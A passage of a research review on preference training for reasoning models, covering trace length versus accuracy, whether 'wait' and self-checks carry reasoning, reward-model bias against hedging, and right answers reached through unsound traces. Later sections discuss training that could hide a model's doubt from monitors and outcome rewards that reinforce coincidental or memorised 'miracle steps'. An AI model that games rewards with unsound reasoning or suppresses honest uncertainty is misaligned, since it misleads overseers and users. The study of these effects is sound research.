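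LCPO shortened the output most even though its formula does not include the number of tokens. A model can evidently learn brevity without a loss that is summed over every token. Training also limited each sequence to about 2,300 tokens, which may have helped. If the software cut longer traces at that point, the model was trained on the endings of many chosen traces but few rejected ones.

On six mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's mean accuracy went from 69.5% to 69.2% while its responses became 54% shorter on average. A 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 56.8% to 56.9% with responses 57% shorter. The largest drop was on AIME 2024, where the bigger model fell from 51.5% to 48.8%. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, which the training data did not cover, the two models gained 3.5 and 4.5 points. Shorter traces may have a separate drawback for anyone who monitors them.

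Yang and colleagues had trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the long trace. The two studies used different losses and tests, but together they approximate an experiment that reverses the length preference. Training on their labels changed length in opposite directions, and accuracy did not rise in either study.

Hong and colleagues also trained on 52 problems that the model had failed all 16 times, with the shortest wrong response chosen over the longest wrong one. Accuracy was 92.0% on MATH500 and 92.5% on GSM8K, so training without any right answers did no visible harm. Lee and colleagues saw something similar with pairs in which the preferred answer was wrong. Hong and colleagues' model shortened its MATH500 responses only to 3,130 tokens after training on the hard problems, compared with 2,033 after training on the easy ones. The chosen responses averaged 3,681 tokens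 on the hard problems and 2,232 on the easy ones, so the length of the model's responses followed the length of the chosen examples.

### A gain that depends on the token limit

Some training on short traces seems to do more than preserve accuracy. An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, edited the traces of an R1-distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters before using them as chosen responses. The method has four steps:

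1. Split a trace into segments at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively".
2. After each segment, make the model answer at once, ten times over, and find the earliest point at which all ten answers are right.
3. Cut the trace there, add a sentence saying that this is enough to derive the answer, and keep the shortest correct ending out of four.
4. Have a larger model propose segments to delete, and delete each one only if the answer stays right without it.

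In each pair, the rejected response was the longest unedited trace for the same problem. After training with SimPO on these pairs, the model's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 70.3% on AMC 2023, a set of high-school competition problems, and from 21.4% to 28.0% on AIME 2024. Its average response on AIME shrank from 7,359 tokens to 5,877.

However, An and colleagues stopped every response at 8,192 tokens. An average of 7,359 under that limit means many attempts must have hit it before reaching an answer. Hong and colleagues tested the same model without further training and allowed 32,768 tokens. It scored 70.6% on AMC and 29.2% on AIME 2024, about the same as the trained model under the 8,192-token limit. Much of the improvement could therefore come from finishing in time. That helps anyone working within a fixed token limit, but it doesn't show that the model reasons better. On DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview,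 a model that wrote shorter traces to begin with, the method raised the AIME 2024 score by 1.7 points and lowered the AIME 2025 score by 1.7.

After An and colleagues edited the traces that had ended in a wrong answer, 15.6% of them led to the right one. This gives some support to Feng and colleagues' finding that failed exploration harms the reasoning after it, but part of the improvement is due to selection, because the procedure uses the known answer to decide where to cut and which ending to keep.

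### When short traces cost accuracy

Other experiments found real losses. *ChainPrune* reproduces a recipe from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model Moonshot AI released in 2025. In each pair, the chosen response is the shortest correct one, and the rejected response is either correct and at least 1.5 times as long, or wrong and longer. The table gives accuracy for the R1-distilled 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over 16 runs.

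| Test | Before training | DPO on Kimi-style pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 51.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.3 | 38.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| MATH500 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.3 | 17.0 |

The long-trace view predicts such losses, but a smaller model trained the same way did not show them. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model gained 1.9 points on both AIME 2025 and AMC, lost 0.8 on AIME 2024 and did not change on LiveCodeBench.

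*ChainPrune* attributes the damage to the loss function. Write $g_w$ for the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(z_w\mid x)$, the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen response's log-probability fastest, and $g_l$ for the same quantity for the rejected response. A DPO update moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\delta_w=\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle,\qquad \delta_l=\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2.$$

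The margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows by $\delta_w-\delta_l=\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the loss improves. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. Two traces by the same model for the same problem share many steps, so their gradients can point in similar directions.

Suppose that $g_w$ has norm 1, $g_l$ has norm 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Their inner product is 1.2, so $\delta_w=-0.2$ and $\delta_l=-2.8$. Both responses become less likely, including the preferred one. If the norms are swapped, $\delta_w=2.8$ and $\delta_l=0.2$, and both responses become more likely.

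A longer trace sums gradients over more tokens, so its total gradient is often larger. On this account, training tends to lower the probability of both traces when the chosen one is shorter and raise both when it is longer. This would also help explain why Lu and colleagues' model lost nine points when they trained it on pairs in which the chosen trace was shorter.

*ChainPrune* tracked 1,000 pairs during DPO. Both responses became less likely in 75.4% of pairs and more likely in 21.2%. In only 3.4% did the chosen response become more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. SimPO did better, but the probabilities of both responses still rose or fell together in 85.6% of pairs.

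The remedy is the imitation term that Pang and colleagues added to DPO, which gives $g_w$ extra weight. If the weight in the example doubles, the chosen response changes by $2-1.2=0.8$ and the rejected one by $2.4-4=-1.6$, so they move apart. On the Kimi-style pairs, adding the term raised accuracy from 51.3% to 55.8% on AIME 2024 and from 90.4% to 92.8% on MATH500. It also shortened correct answers on MATH500 from 2,777 tokens to 2,373. Because the labels were the same, the preference for short traces can't have caused the damage by itself.

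Hong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about imitation, and their plain DPO run lost almost nothing on the same starting model. The amount of training may explain the difference. They stopped after 400 pairs, whereas *ChainPrune* drew its pairs from almost 10,000 problems. A steady fall in the probability of good traces might affect the answers only after many updates. No experiment has yet varied the number of pairs with everything else fixed.

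Token count is also an incomplete measure of brevity. After DPO on the Kimi-style pairs, correct AIME 2024 answers fell from 7,346 tokens to 6,144, but the model split them into more steps (306, up from 253). In the training data, the correct response with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps for only 34% of problems.

*ChainPrune* therefore selects for both. It breaks the sampled traces for a problem into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, provided that swapping one for the other doesn't make the model less certain of the text. It then picks a path through the resulting tree that is correct and short in both tokens and steps. With DPO and the imitation term, this gave 58.3% on AIME 2024, 93.0% on MATH500 and 35.0% on LiveCodeBench, all above the untrained model. The 3.5-point rise on AIME could be due to chance, since it is about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference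 between two 16-run averages, based on the spread that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for this model.

Judge models also counted 58% fewer faulty steps in the trained model's MATH500 traces. The traces had 51% fewer steps in total, which could account for most of that decline.

### When the better trace is also the longer one

The reverse problem arises when the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones. In *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took prompts in mathematics, programming, science and other fields and paired a good response from DeepSeek-R1 with one that had failed verification. The chosen responses averaged 25,147 characters and the rejected ones 22,663, whereas wrong answers are usually longer.

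DeepDistill-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, was trained with plain DPO and with LD-DPO, the correction by Liu and colleagues that gives less weight to tokens beyond the shorter response's length. Those tokens counted for 30% of their usual weight. The table gives scores, with average token counts in brackets.

| Test | Before | DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.8 (10,269) | 78.5 (12,260) | 77.5 (11,533) |
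| GPQA-Diamond | 66.3 (6,109) | 65.7 (8,502) | 66.3 (7,634) |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.2 (10,735) | 64.2 (12,709) | 67.1 (12,669) |
| IFEval | 72.8 (1,073) | 59.7 (1,363) | 74.5 (1,307) |
| Arena-Hard | 78.9 (3,181) | 86.4 (4,361) | 89.0 (4,080) |
| Mean | 71.6 (6,273) | 70.9 (7,839) | 74.9 (7,445) |

LD-DPO removed only about a quarter of the growth in length, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain would remain at the original length. It does show that accuracy doesn't depend on length alone. On LiveCodeBench, the two trained models wrote almost equally long responses, but the one trained with LD-DPO scored 2.9 points higher.

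Tian and colleagues attribute DPO's collapse on IFEval, which tests instruction following, to its bias towards long responses. The token counts barely support this explanation, because LD-DPO's responses were only 4% shorter but scored 15 points higher. LD-DPO's discount also changes which tokens receive credit, which may have mattered more than response length. IFEval alone accounts for about three-quarters of LD-DPO's lead in mean score. DPO led by one point on AIME 2024, a difference of less than one question out of 30.

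A length correction that lowers scores immediately after DPO may still be worth keeping. When Ettinger and colleagues trained the chat model Olmo 3 Instruct, they controlled for length because a fifth of their pairs differed by more than about 540 tokens. The control made the model's responses much shorter and lowered performance somewhat after DPO, but they found that a more concise model could do better after the reinforcement learning that followed. Comparing corrections only at the DPO stage would miss this effect. It may not carry over to reasoning models, because the text in a reasoning trace contributes more to reaching the answer than the extra sentences in a chat response do.

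### Does the trace need to be in the comparison?

Most of the difference in length between two responses comes from their traces, so another way to control it is to leave the traces out. The mixed loss of Zhu and colleagues, which they call Bias-Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO), goes halfway. Its gradient is a weighted average of the whole-trace gradient, $g_t$, and the gradient from answers without a trace, $g_e$:

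$$g_c=\alpha g_t+(1-\alpha)g_e,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The ideal gradient comes from the loss that sums over all possible traces. A gradient computed from one sampled trace changes from sample to sample, and its variance is how much it spreads around its own average. A gradient computed without traces avoids that noise but may consistently point in a wrong direction, which is its bias. For either gradient, the expected squared distance from the ideal is the squared bias plus the variance.

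For a fixed pair of answers, the variance from sampling traces falls to $\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g_t)$, a quarter of its original size at $\alpha=0.5$. This is limited evidence for mixing, because simply halving $g_t$ would reduce the variance equally. The stronger result is that some value of $\alpha$ brings the mixture at least as close to the ideal gradient as the better of its two parts. Finding that value requires knowing the biases, which depend on the ideal gradient, and nobody can compute that gradient. Zhu and colleagues used $\alpha=0.5$ in every experiment.

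Their measurements show that traces add noise, but the amount varies widely between models. Over five responses to the same prompt, the log-probability of a response varied 10.2 times as much with reasoning on as with reasoning off for the R1-distilled 7-billion-parameter model. The ratio was 3.7 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.2 for a newer 8-billion-parameter model. BVPO's lead over DPO on the chat test Arena-Hard follows the same order, at 5.1, 3.6 and 2.8 points, which is the expected pattern if noise is the problem. But three models are too few to confirm this, and BVPO also trained on a second set of pairs that DPO didn't use, which may explain some of its lead.

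Mean accuracy on six mathematics tests improved, even though the training data was general conversation and the reward model ranked the responses using only their final answers.

| Model | Before | DPO | BVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 44.7 | 47.8 | 48.7 |
| R1-distilled, 7 billion parameters | 60.5 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 74.7 | 75.2 | 76.1 |

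Halving a trace's usual weight in the loss therefore doesn't have to reduce mathematical ability. Zhu and colleagues don't report the length of the trained models' mathematics responses, so longer reasoning could explain some of the improvement.

The missing experiment would set $\alpha=0$, removing traces from the comparison. If this worked as well as the mixture, developers could teach preferences about answers without rewarding any particular length or wording in the trace. The traces might still change, since the same parameters produce both traces and answers. If it did worse, comparing traces would be adding something that the answers lack.

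### The same plan at two lengths

Training experiments change many things about a model at once, so comparing long and short traces from a model without retraining it tests more directly whether length itself affects accuracy. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired traces that followed the same plan but differed in length by a factor of at least 1.5. A judge model read the traces with the numbers masked and decided whether their plans matched.

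Without this matching, longer traces appear to reduce accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, because the model wrote most on attempts that were going badly. With the plan held fixed, the correlation almost disappeared. The table gives the accuracy of the longer trace minus that of the shorter one on MATH500, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

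| Models | Advantage of the longer trace |
|---|---|
| Five R1-distilled models | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) |
| Thirteen other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) |
| Five models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) |

The pattern held for both groups of reasoning models when Claude Opus 4.8 replaced the first judge, and the R1-distilled models' advantage rose to 3.2 points. Models that other developers had trained from the same base and teacher showed no such advantage, so it seems specific to DeepSeek's weights.

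That exception matters because Hong and colleagues, An and colleagues, *ChainPrune* and Zhu and colleagues all ran experiments on R1-distilled models. If extra text raises these models' scores by about two points, shortening their traces should lower their scores slightly more than it would for other models. Hong and colleagues' small losses on AIME and AMC would be consistent with that. Other reasoning models might lose even less from shorter traces, but someone would have to train them to find out.

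Wang and Reid also padded concise traces with fluent filler that carried no reasoning, making them about as long as more detailed traces, and gave them to six models to complete. The filler changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points compared with the concise traces. Detailed reasoning of similar length beat the filler on every model, by 2 to 25 points, so the gain came mostly from the content of the extra tokens.

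Matching the plans leaves out the main benefit claimed for long traces. When a model abandons a dead end and tries another approach, its plan changes, so its trace has no match among the attempts that kept to the old plan. The comparison shows that spelling out a given plan at greater length rarely helps, but it doesn't test whether searching for a better plan does.

### How many tokens a hard problem needs

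Traces can also become too short. Hong and colleagues compared LCPO with L1, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model to keep to a token limit. One 7-billion-parameter version of L1 wrote about 3,300 to 3,700 tokens on each of the six mathematics tests, whatever their difficulty. This doubled the original model's length on the GSM8K word problems, where accuracy rose by half a point. On AIME 2024, it cut the length from 13,411 tokens to 3,442, and accuracy fell from 51.5% to 21.0%.

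LCPO did not fix the response length, and the trained model used 796 tokens on GSM8K and 6,892 on AIME. Before training, the model wrote more on the easiest MATH500 problems than on slightly harder ones. After training, its responses got steadily longer as the problems got harder, even though the training pairs came only from problems it always solved.

A second version of L1, which treats the limit as a maximum, can be compared with the LCPO model at nearly equal length. On AMC 2023, this version of L1 averaged 3,197 tokens and scored 75.9%, while the LCPO model averaged 3,108 and scored 86.9%. The two methods differ in their training data as well as their losses, but the 11-point gap must come from something other than average length. Possible explanations include how each model divided its tokens between easy and hard problems, and the quality of its reasoning.

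The length view is correct that a few hundred preference pairs can set how much a model writes, but wrong that accuracy follows. Reasoning models of this kind use so many more tokens than they need that halving their traces lowers accuracy only slightly on most tests, and lengthening the traces further raises it little. Length affects accuracy when a limit cuts into work that a hard problem requires, as it did for L1 on AIME. The gains that remain at equal or shorter length, such as LD-DPO's on LiveCodeBench, are a few points at most. They are consistent with the contrast view but do not prove it.

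## Whether "wait", hedging and self-checks carry reasoning

A model that learns to write "wait, let me check" may have learned to check its work, or only to sound as if it does. A rise in accuracy doesn't show which, because the model may have improved for other reasons. Where the model learned the phrase, and whether the phrase tends to follow a mistake, are better evidence.

### Where "wait" comes from

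In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They sampled solutions to MATH500 problems before and after each stage of training and counted every spelling of the word. They classed a model as not using "wait" if the word appeared fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
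|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a base model that lacks the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base that lacks it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Later training of a base that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The first row covers 18 runs in which developers skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Part of that rise is an artefact of the base model doing badly with the prompt template, but the trained model can clearly solve hard problems without the word. The one exception, a 4-billion-parameter model, used it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly when it began correcting its own work.

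SFT on traces had the opposite effect, and models trained this way almost always learned to use the word. This matters for studies of preference training because they often start from such models. Yang and colleagues saw reflection markers increase during DPO, but their model had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Kou and colleagues measured 3.19 uses of the word per 1,000 tokens in Bespoke-Stratos-7B, another model trained on the same traces, and found none in their samples from its parent model.

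They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait," until it used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it wrote "wait" zero times in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of its early responses had run into the length limit and earned no reward, so training might have removed the word just by shortening the text. But "wait" also almost disappeared when the limit was 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072. In that version, accuracy reached 68.2%, compared with 66.6% for a control model fine-tuned with "Next," in place of "Wait,".

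So the planted word contributed little, but it only opened sentences in short, finished solutions. A "wait" that introduces a real check could contribute more. Counting particular words can also miss checks that a model introduces in other ways. In Kou and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math models, nearly all the sentence openers that could signal a revision were "however".

### "Wait" as an alarm

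To find out what the word signals, Kou and colleagues took a series of correct steps for each problem and made a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and they recorded whether a marker appeared within two sentences. The hit rate (HR) is how often it appeared after an error, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is how often it appeared when there was none. Two measures from signal detection theory combine these rates:

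$$d'=z(\mathrm{HR})-z(\mathrm{FA}),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(\mathrm{HR})+z(\mathrm{FA})\big].$$

The function $z$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. Sensitivity, $d'$, is zero if the marker is equally common after correct and faulty steps, and it grows as the marker better distinguishes the two. The criterion, $c$, falls as the marker becomes more common overall. A model that wrote "wait" more often after correct and faulty steps alike would have a higher hit rate and a lower $c$, but not a higher $d'$.

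The table gives the results for "wait" in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, whose late pretraining data included reasoning traces, and in the same model after reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an injected error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion, $c$ | 0.46 | 0.01 |

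For the trained model, $z(0.737)$ is 0.63 and $z(0.254)$ is −0.66, which gives the values in the last column. Training made "wait" more common and a better detector of errors, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that it would lose its connection to errors. This is the best evidence that the word is more than a stylistic habit in these models.

Even after training, "wait" is a weak sign of an error. If one step in 20 contained an error, about 13% of the trained model's uses of "wait" would point to a real one, up from 11% for the base model. Many uses resemble "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already right.

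The test covers only arithmetic errors, and it records whether the marker appears but not whether the model then fixes the mistake. Kou and colleagues also tested whether "Wait," causes re-checking by inserting it after a correct step. According to a judge model, the trained model then revised the step 20.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% after "Next,". However, the judge agreed poorly with human labels, and an automatic measure meant to replace it failed its own validity check. It is therefore still unclear whether the word itself makes a model re-check.

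A small human audit suggests that revisions became more common along with the word. Based on experts' labels for 60 sentences, the estimated share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% for the base model to 15.9% late in training, though the second figure could plausibly be from 4% to 36%. One judge model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall, so automatic counts of self-correction need checking against human ones.

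### A lead from Olmo 3

None of these experiments isolates preference training. Kou and colleagues come closest with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a model from Ettinger and colleagues. Its SFT checkpoints end at about 4.8 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, and 91.7% of those uses have the form "Wait," with a capital and a comma. The next series starts with the checkpoint after DPO, which has about 3.9 uses per 1,000 tokens, only 55.0% of them in that form.

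If the two series are comparable, DPO made the word slightly rarer and changed its punctuation. The new use of commas would fit the view that pairs teach surface features, but if preference training inflated stock phrases, we would expect the word to become more common. The chosen traces all came from Qwen3 32B, so the trained model could have picked up these patterns from them.

The difference between the last SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint is still unconfirmed. Kou and colleagues warn against comparing rates from separate series, because sampling settings can change them greatly. In the reinforcement learning run from the Olmo 3 base, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the final model's rate from about 12 to 76.5. Sampling both checkpoints on the same problems with the same settings would show whether the difference is real.

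DPO can improve accuracy even when the model never writes "wait". In the older OLMo 2 7B family, accuracy on MATH500 was 25.9% after SFT and 35.0% after DPO, and neither the SFT model nor the DPO model wrote "wait" in Kou and colleagues' samples. These are chat models, though, and do not write long reasoning traces.

### Checks that confirm the first answer

A model can also check its work after it has reached an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used a language model to find every point in a trace where a candidate answer appears. They called everything after the first candidate "reflection" and compared each candidate with the next one. They studied 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of mathematics problems.

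More than 90% of the reflections kept the same answer or rewrote a correct answer in another form. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so reflection looks more like a habit than a response to doubt.

Checking is more useful than the 90% figure suggests. When the first answer is right, as it usually was, a check can only confirm it. If a model gets 80% of its first answers right and checking adds 3 points, checking has corrected about one in seven of its wrong answers. Kang and colleagues also tried stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer. This cut token use by 29.9%, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 5.8 points. Some of that loss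 may come from the detector's mistakes.

These figures exclude checks made before the first complete answer. If a model writes "wait" and catches an arithmetic slip halfway through a derivation, as in Kou and colleagues' test, that check counts as part of the first attempt. "Wait" can therefore be useful for flagging errors during the derivation, even if most checks after that answer change nothing.

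Kang and colleagues then examined what models learn from traces with more reflection. They cut traces at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, and used each resulting set for SFT. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered half as many problems as the set with the least. Even so, models trained on it scored 4.05 points higher on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3, although the models wrote over 5,600 more tokens of reflection per response.

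Imitating reflection thus helped the models without teaching them to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra text exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem. They also varied the share of training traces in which reflection fixed a wrong answer, from none to all. Accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points, with no trend, and the trained models became no better at correcting wrong answers. Similarly, reinforcement learning added 7.7 points to a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy through better first answers and 0.1 through reflection.

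Kang and colleagues did not test DPO, but if the chosen trace in a pair contains more reflection, most of the extra text would confirm an answer the trace had already reached. A model trained on such pairs could learn to write reflections without learning to find errors.

### Review and abandoned attempts

Feng and colleagues found that, among attempts at the same question, traces with less review were more often right. A judge model labelled each passage as progress or review, meaning text that checks, restates or withdraws earlier material. Its labels matched human labels about 90% of the time. Hard questions could lead to both more review and more errors, so they subtracted each question's average from the figures for its 16 traces. The pattern was clearest on hard mathematics, while on easier questions some DeepSeek models did better with more review.

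*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) reports a contrasting result. Verification's share was 2.1 percentage points smaller in incorrect model traces than in correct ones, and evaluation's was 1.7 points smaller. The two results may be compatible, because this study scores verification separately, as one of 28 elements of reasoning, while Feng and colleagues' review category also includes restating and backtracking. Real verification could help a trace even if repetition hurts it.

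Feng and colleagues also used their best predictor, the share of steps in abandoned attempts, to choose between traces. They sampled 64 traces for each AIME 2025 problem and picked the one with the smallest share. This raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13% over a random pick. Picking the trace with the least review generally helped less.

The editing experiment that improved DeepSeek-R1's incorrect traces also worked on GPT-OSS-120b. Removing the first abandoned attempt raised that model's success rate from 28.1% to 36.4%, and removing the last one raised it from 16.5% to 27.3%. Replacing the attempt with a short summary kept most of the benefit for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS-120b, summarizing the first attempt raised the rate to only 29.5%, so even a short summary of an abandoned attempt seems to have led the model back to it.

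The experiment probably overstates the harm. Every edited trace had originally ended in a wrong answer, so cutting it back to an earlier point, further from the failure, would tend to improve the odds of a correct answer whatever the removed text contained. Removing a successful stretch of similar length from the same traces would have measured this effect.

If failed attempts do cause harm, rewarding "wait" is harder to justify, because a preference for traces that often change course would also favour traces with more failed attempts.

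### How raters and reward models treat hedging

Hedging needs separate treatment because "perhaps" or "I think" expresses doubt without implying that a check will follow. A hedge that reflects real doubt helps a reader decide what to verify, so it matters whether preference labels reward or penalize hedging.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for expressions of uncertainty in four preference datasets from the early chat era. These expressions appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, they were preferred 9% less often than plain statements. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so raters seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked confidence.

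The difference between 5.02% and 4.47% is small, and the comparison doesn't hold correctness fixed. In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, chat models' answers were right 32% of the time when they expressed uncertainty and 53% of the time when they expressed certainty. Raters may therefore have rejected some hedged responses because the answers were wrong. A reward model trained on the four datasets showed a much stronger preference against uncertainty. For questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, answers with confident phrases 0.82, and answers with uncertain phrases −1.86.

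Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five of them in *One Bias After Another* (2026), using the same answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a good reward model should rank direct correct answers first, then hedged correct ones, then hedged wrong ones, and direct wrong ones last. All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Adding the hedge to correct answers also reduced the models' accuracy at scoring them above wrong ones by 22.6% on average.

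Fein and colleagues corrected much of the reward models' general bias against hedging without retraining. They averaged a model's internal activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and removed the resulting direction from later activations. The corrected models scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where they had not. The models evidently had some information about their own reliability, which the bias had masked.

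There is less evidence on judge models. Kou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dongryeol Lee and others in which judge models penalised expressions of uncertainty. A judge's instructions can also lead it to penalise hedging in reasoning traces. The judge in *Decomposing the Delta* marked traces down for commentary about the trace itself, which could include "hmm, I'm not sure about this".

Hedging can pay off when a scoring method counts false claims, because a vague claim is harder to mark as false. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, includes a penalty to prevent this. If a caption contains $n$ uncertain phrases and its length allows $n_{\text{free}}$, the reward becomes

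$$R\,e^{-0.1\max(0,\;n-n_{\text{free}})}.$$

Using five phrases too many reduces the reward by about 39%. Training can encourage or discourage hedging, depending on how the score treats uncertain claims.

### Hedges as a sign of error

Hedges in final answers are a poor guide to mistakes. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the degree of hedging separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

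Reasoning traces may be more informative. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) examined traces from seven models on three datasets and found that the 25.4% without any hedges led to a correct answer 96.1% of the time. Overall accuracy was about 80%, so traces with at least one hedge must still have been right about three-quarters of the time. The absence of hedges is therefore good evidence of a right answer, but a single "perhaps" is only weak evidence of a wrong one. Easy questions probably explain part of the pattern, since they lead to both confident traces and right answers.

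Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, allowed for this by comparing traces for the same problem, adjusting for trace length and model. On visual puzzles, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones. On a relational reasoning task, wrong traces were distinguished by repetition instead. Wang's list of hedges includes "wait" and "hmm", so the first result counts attempts to check as well as expressions of doubt. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) avoids some of this overlap. In that study, words such as "might" and "could" and phrases such as "I think" were more common in incorrect explanations.

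People respond to such signals. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, participants chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when a model sounded unsure, and relied on plain statements about 90% of the time. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that when only wrong messages carried hedges, people's acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%. When hedges were placed according to the model's own uncertainty, 13 of 42 landed on correct messages, and the hedges no longer significantly improved people's ability to tell correct messages from wrong ones.

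None of these studies isolates hedging in DPO on long reasoning traces, but their figures allow an estimate for pairs labelled by a checker. If the rates in *SELFDOUBT* held for such a dataset, about 30% of correct traces and 5% of wrong ones would contain no hedges. By the formula that Curci and colleagues use for such cues, a rule that prefers the trace without hedges would pick the correct one about 63% of the time. That is as good as the "choose the longer answer" rule on the most length-biased of the chat datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied. The true figure for the hedging rule is probably lower, because both traces in a pair answer the same question.

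Training on such pairs could therefore reduce hedging even if the model's reasoning stayed the same. The model would make the same mistakes but express less doubt about them, and a monitor could no longer treat the absence of hedges as a good sign.

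## Whether the preferred trace is the sound one

The contrast view works only if the chosen trace in most pairs is better reasoned than the rejected one, which depends on how the pairs are labeled. A checker that reads only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as sound reasoning. A judge model that reads the traces can do better, but it may prefer a trace for its length or wording.

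### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a model has to find the area of the region where $y\ge|x|$ and $y\le 3-|x|$. The region is a square standing on one corner, 3 units wide and 3 units high. Its area is half the width times the height, or $\tfrac12\times3\times3=4.5$.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, show a trace that an RLVR-trained model wrote for this problem. The trace describes the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), although two of those points lie outside the region. It then calculates the area using a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also gives 4.5. The base is twice the true width and the height is half the true height, so the two errors cancel.

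A checker would accept this answer, so DPO could reinforce the false triangle, just as it could reinforce cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. If the rejected trace had described the square correctly but made an error in the last multiplication, training would push the model away from the better argument.

Accidents like this should matter less over many pairs, because the same two errors will rarely cancel on another problem. But more pairs won't reduce the effect of a shortcut that keeps producing right answers. For example, if a model can recall the answers to well-known problems, a label based on the answer will favour recall as consistently as it favours sound reasoning.

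### How often right answers have unsound traces

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had people read traces with right answers from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for final answers only. They sorted the unsound traces into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64. In 21 cases, the correct result appeared with no derivation, which they call a Miracle Step.

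The researchers tested where the Miracle Steps came from by making the model answer without writing a reasoning trace and looking at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose traces had Miracle Steps, and for 63% of those whose traces had other flaws. The researchers suggest that the model had memorised some answers during pretraining and jumped to them when its derivation failed.

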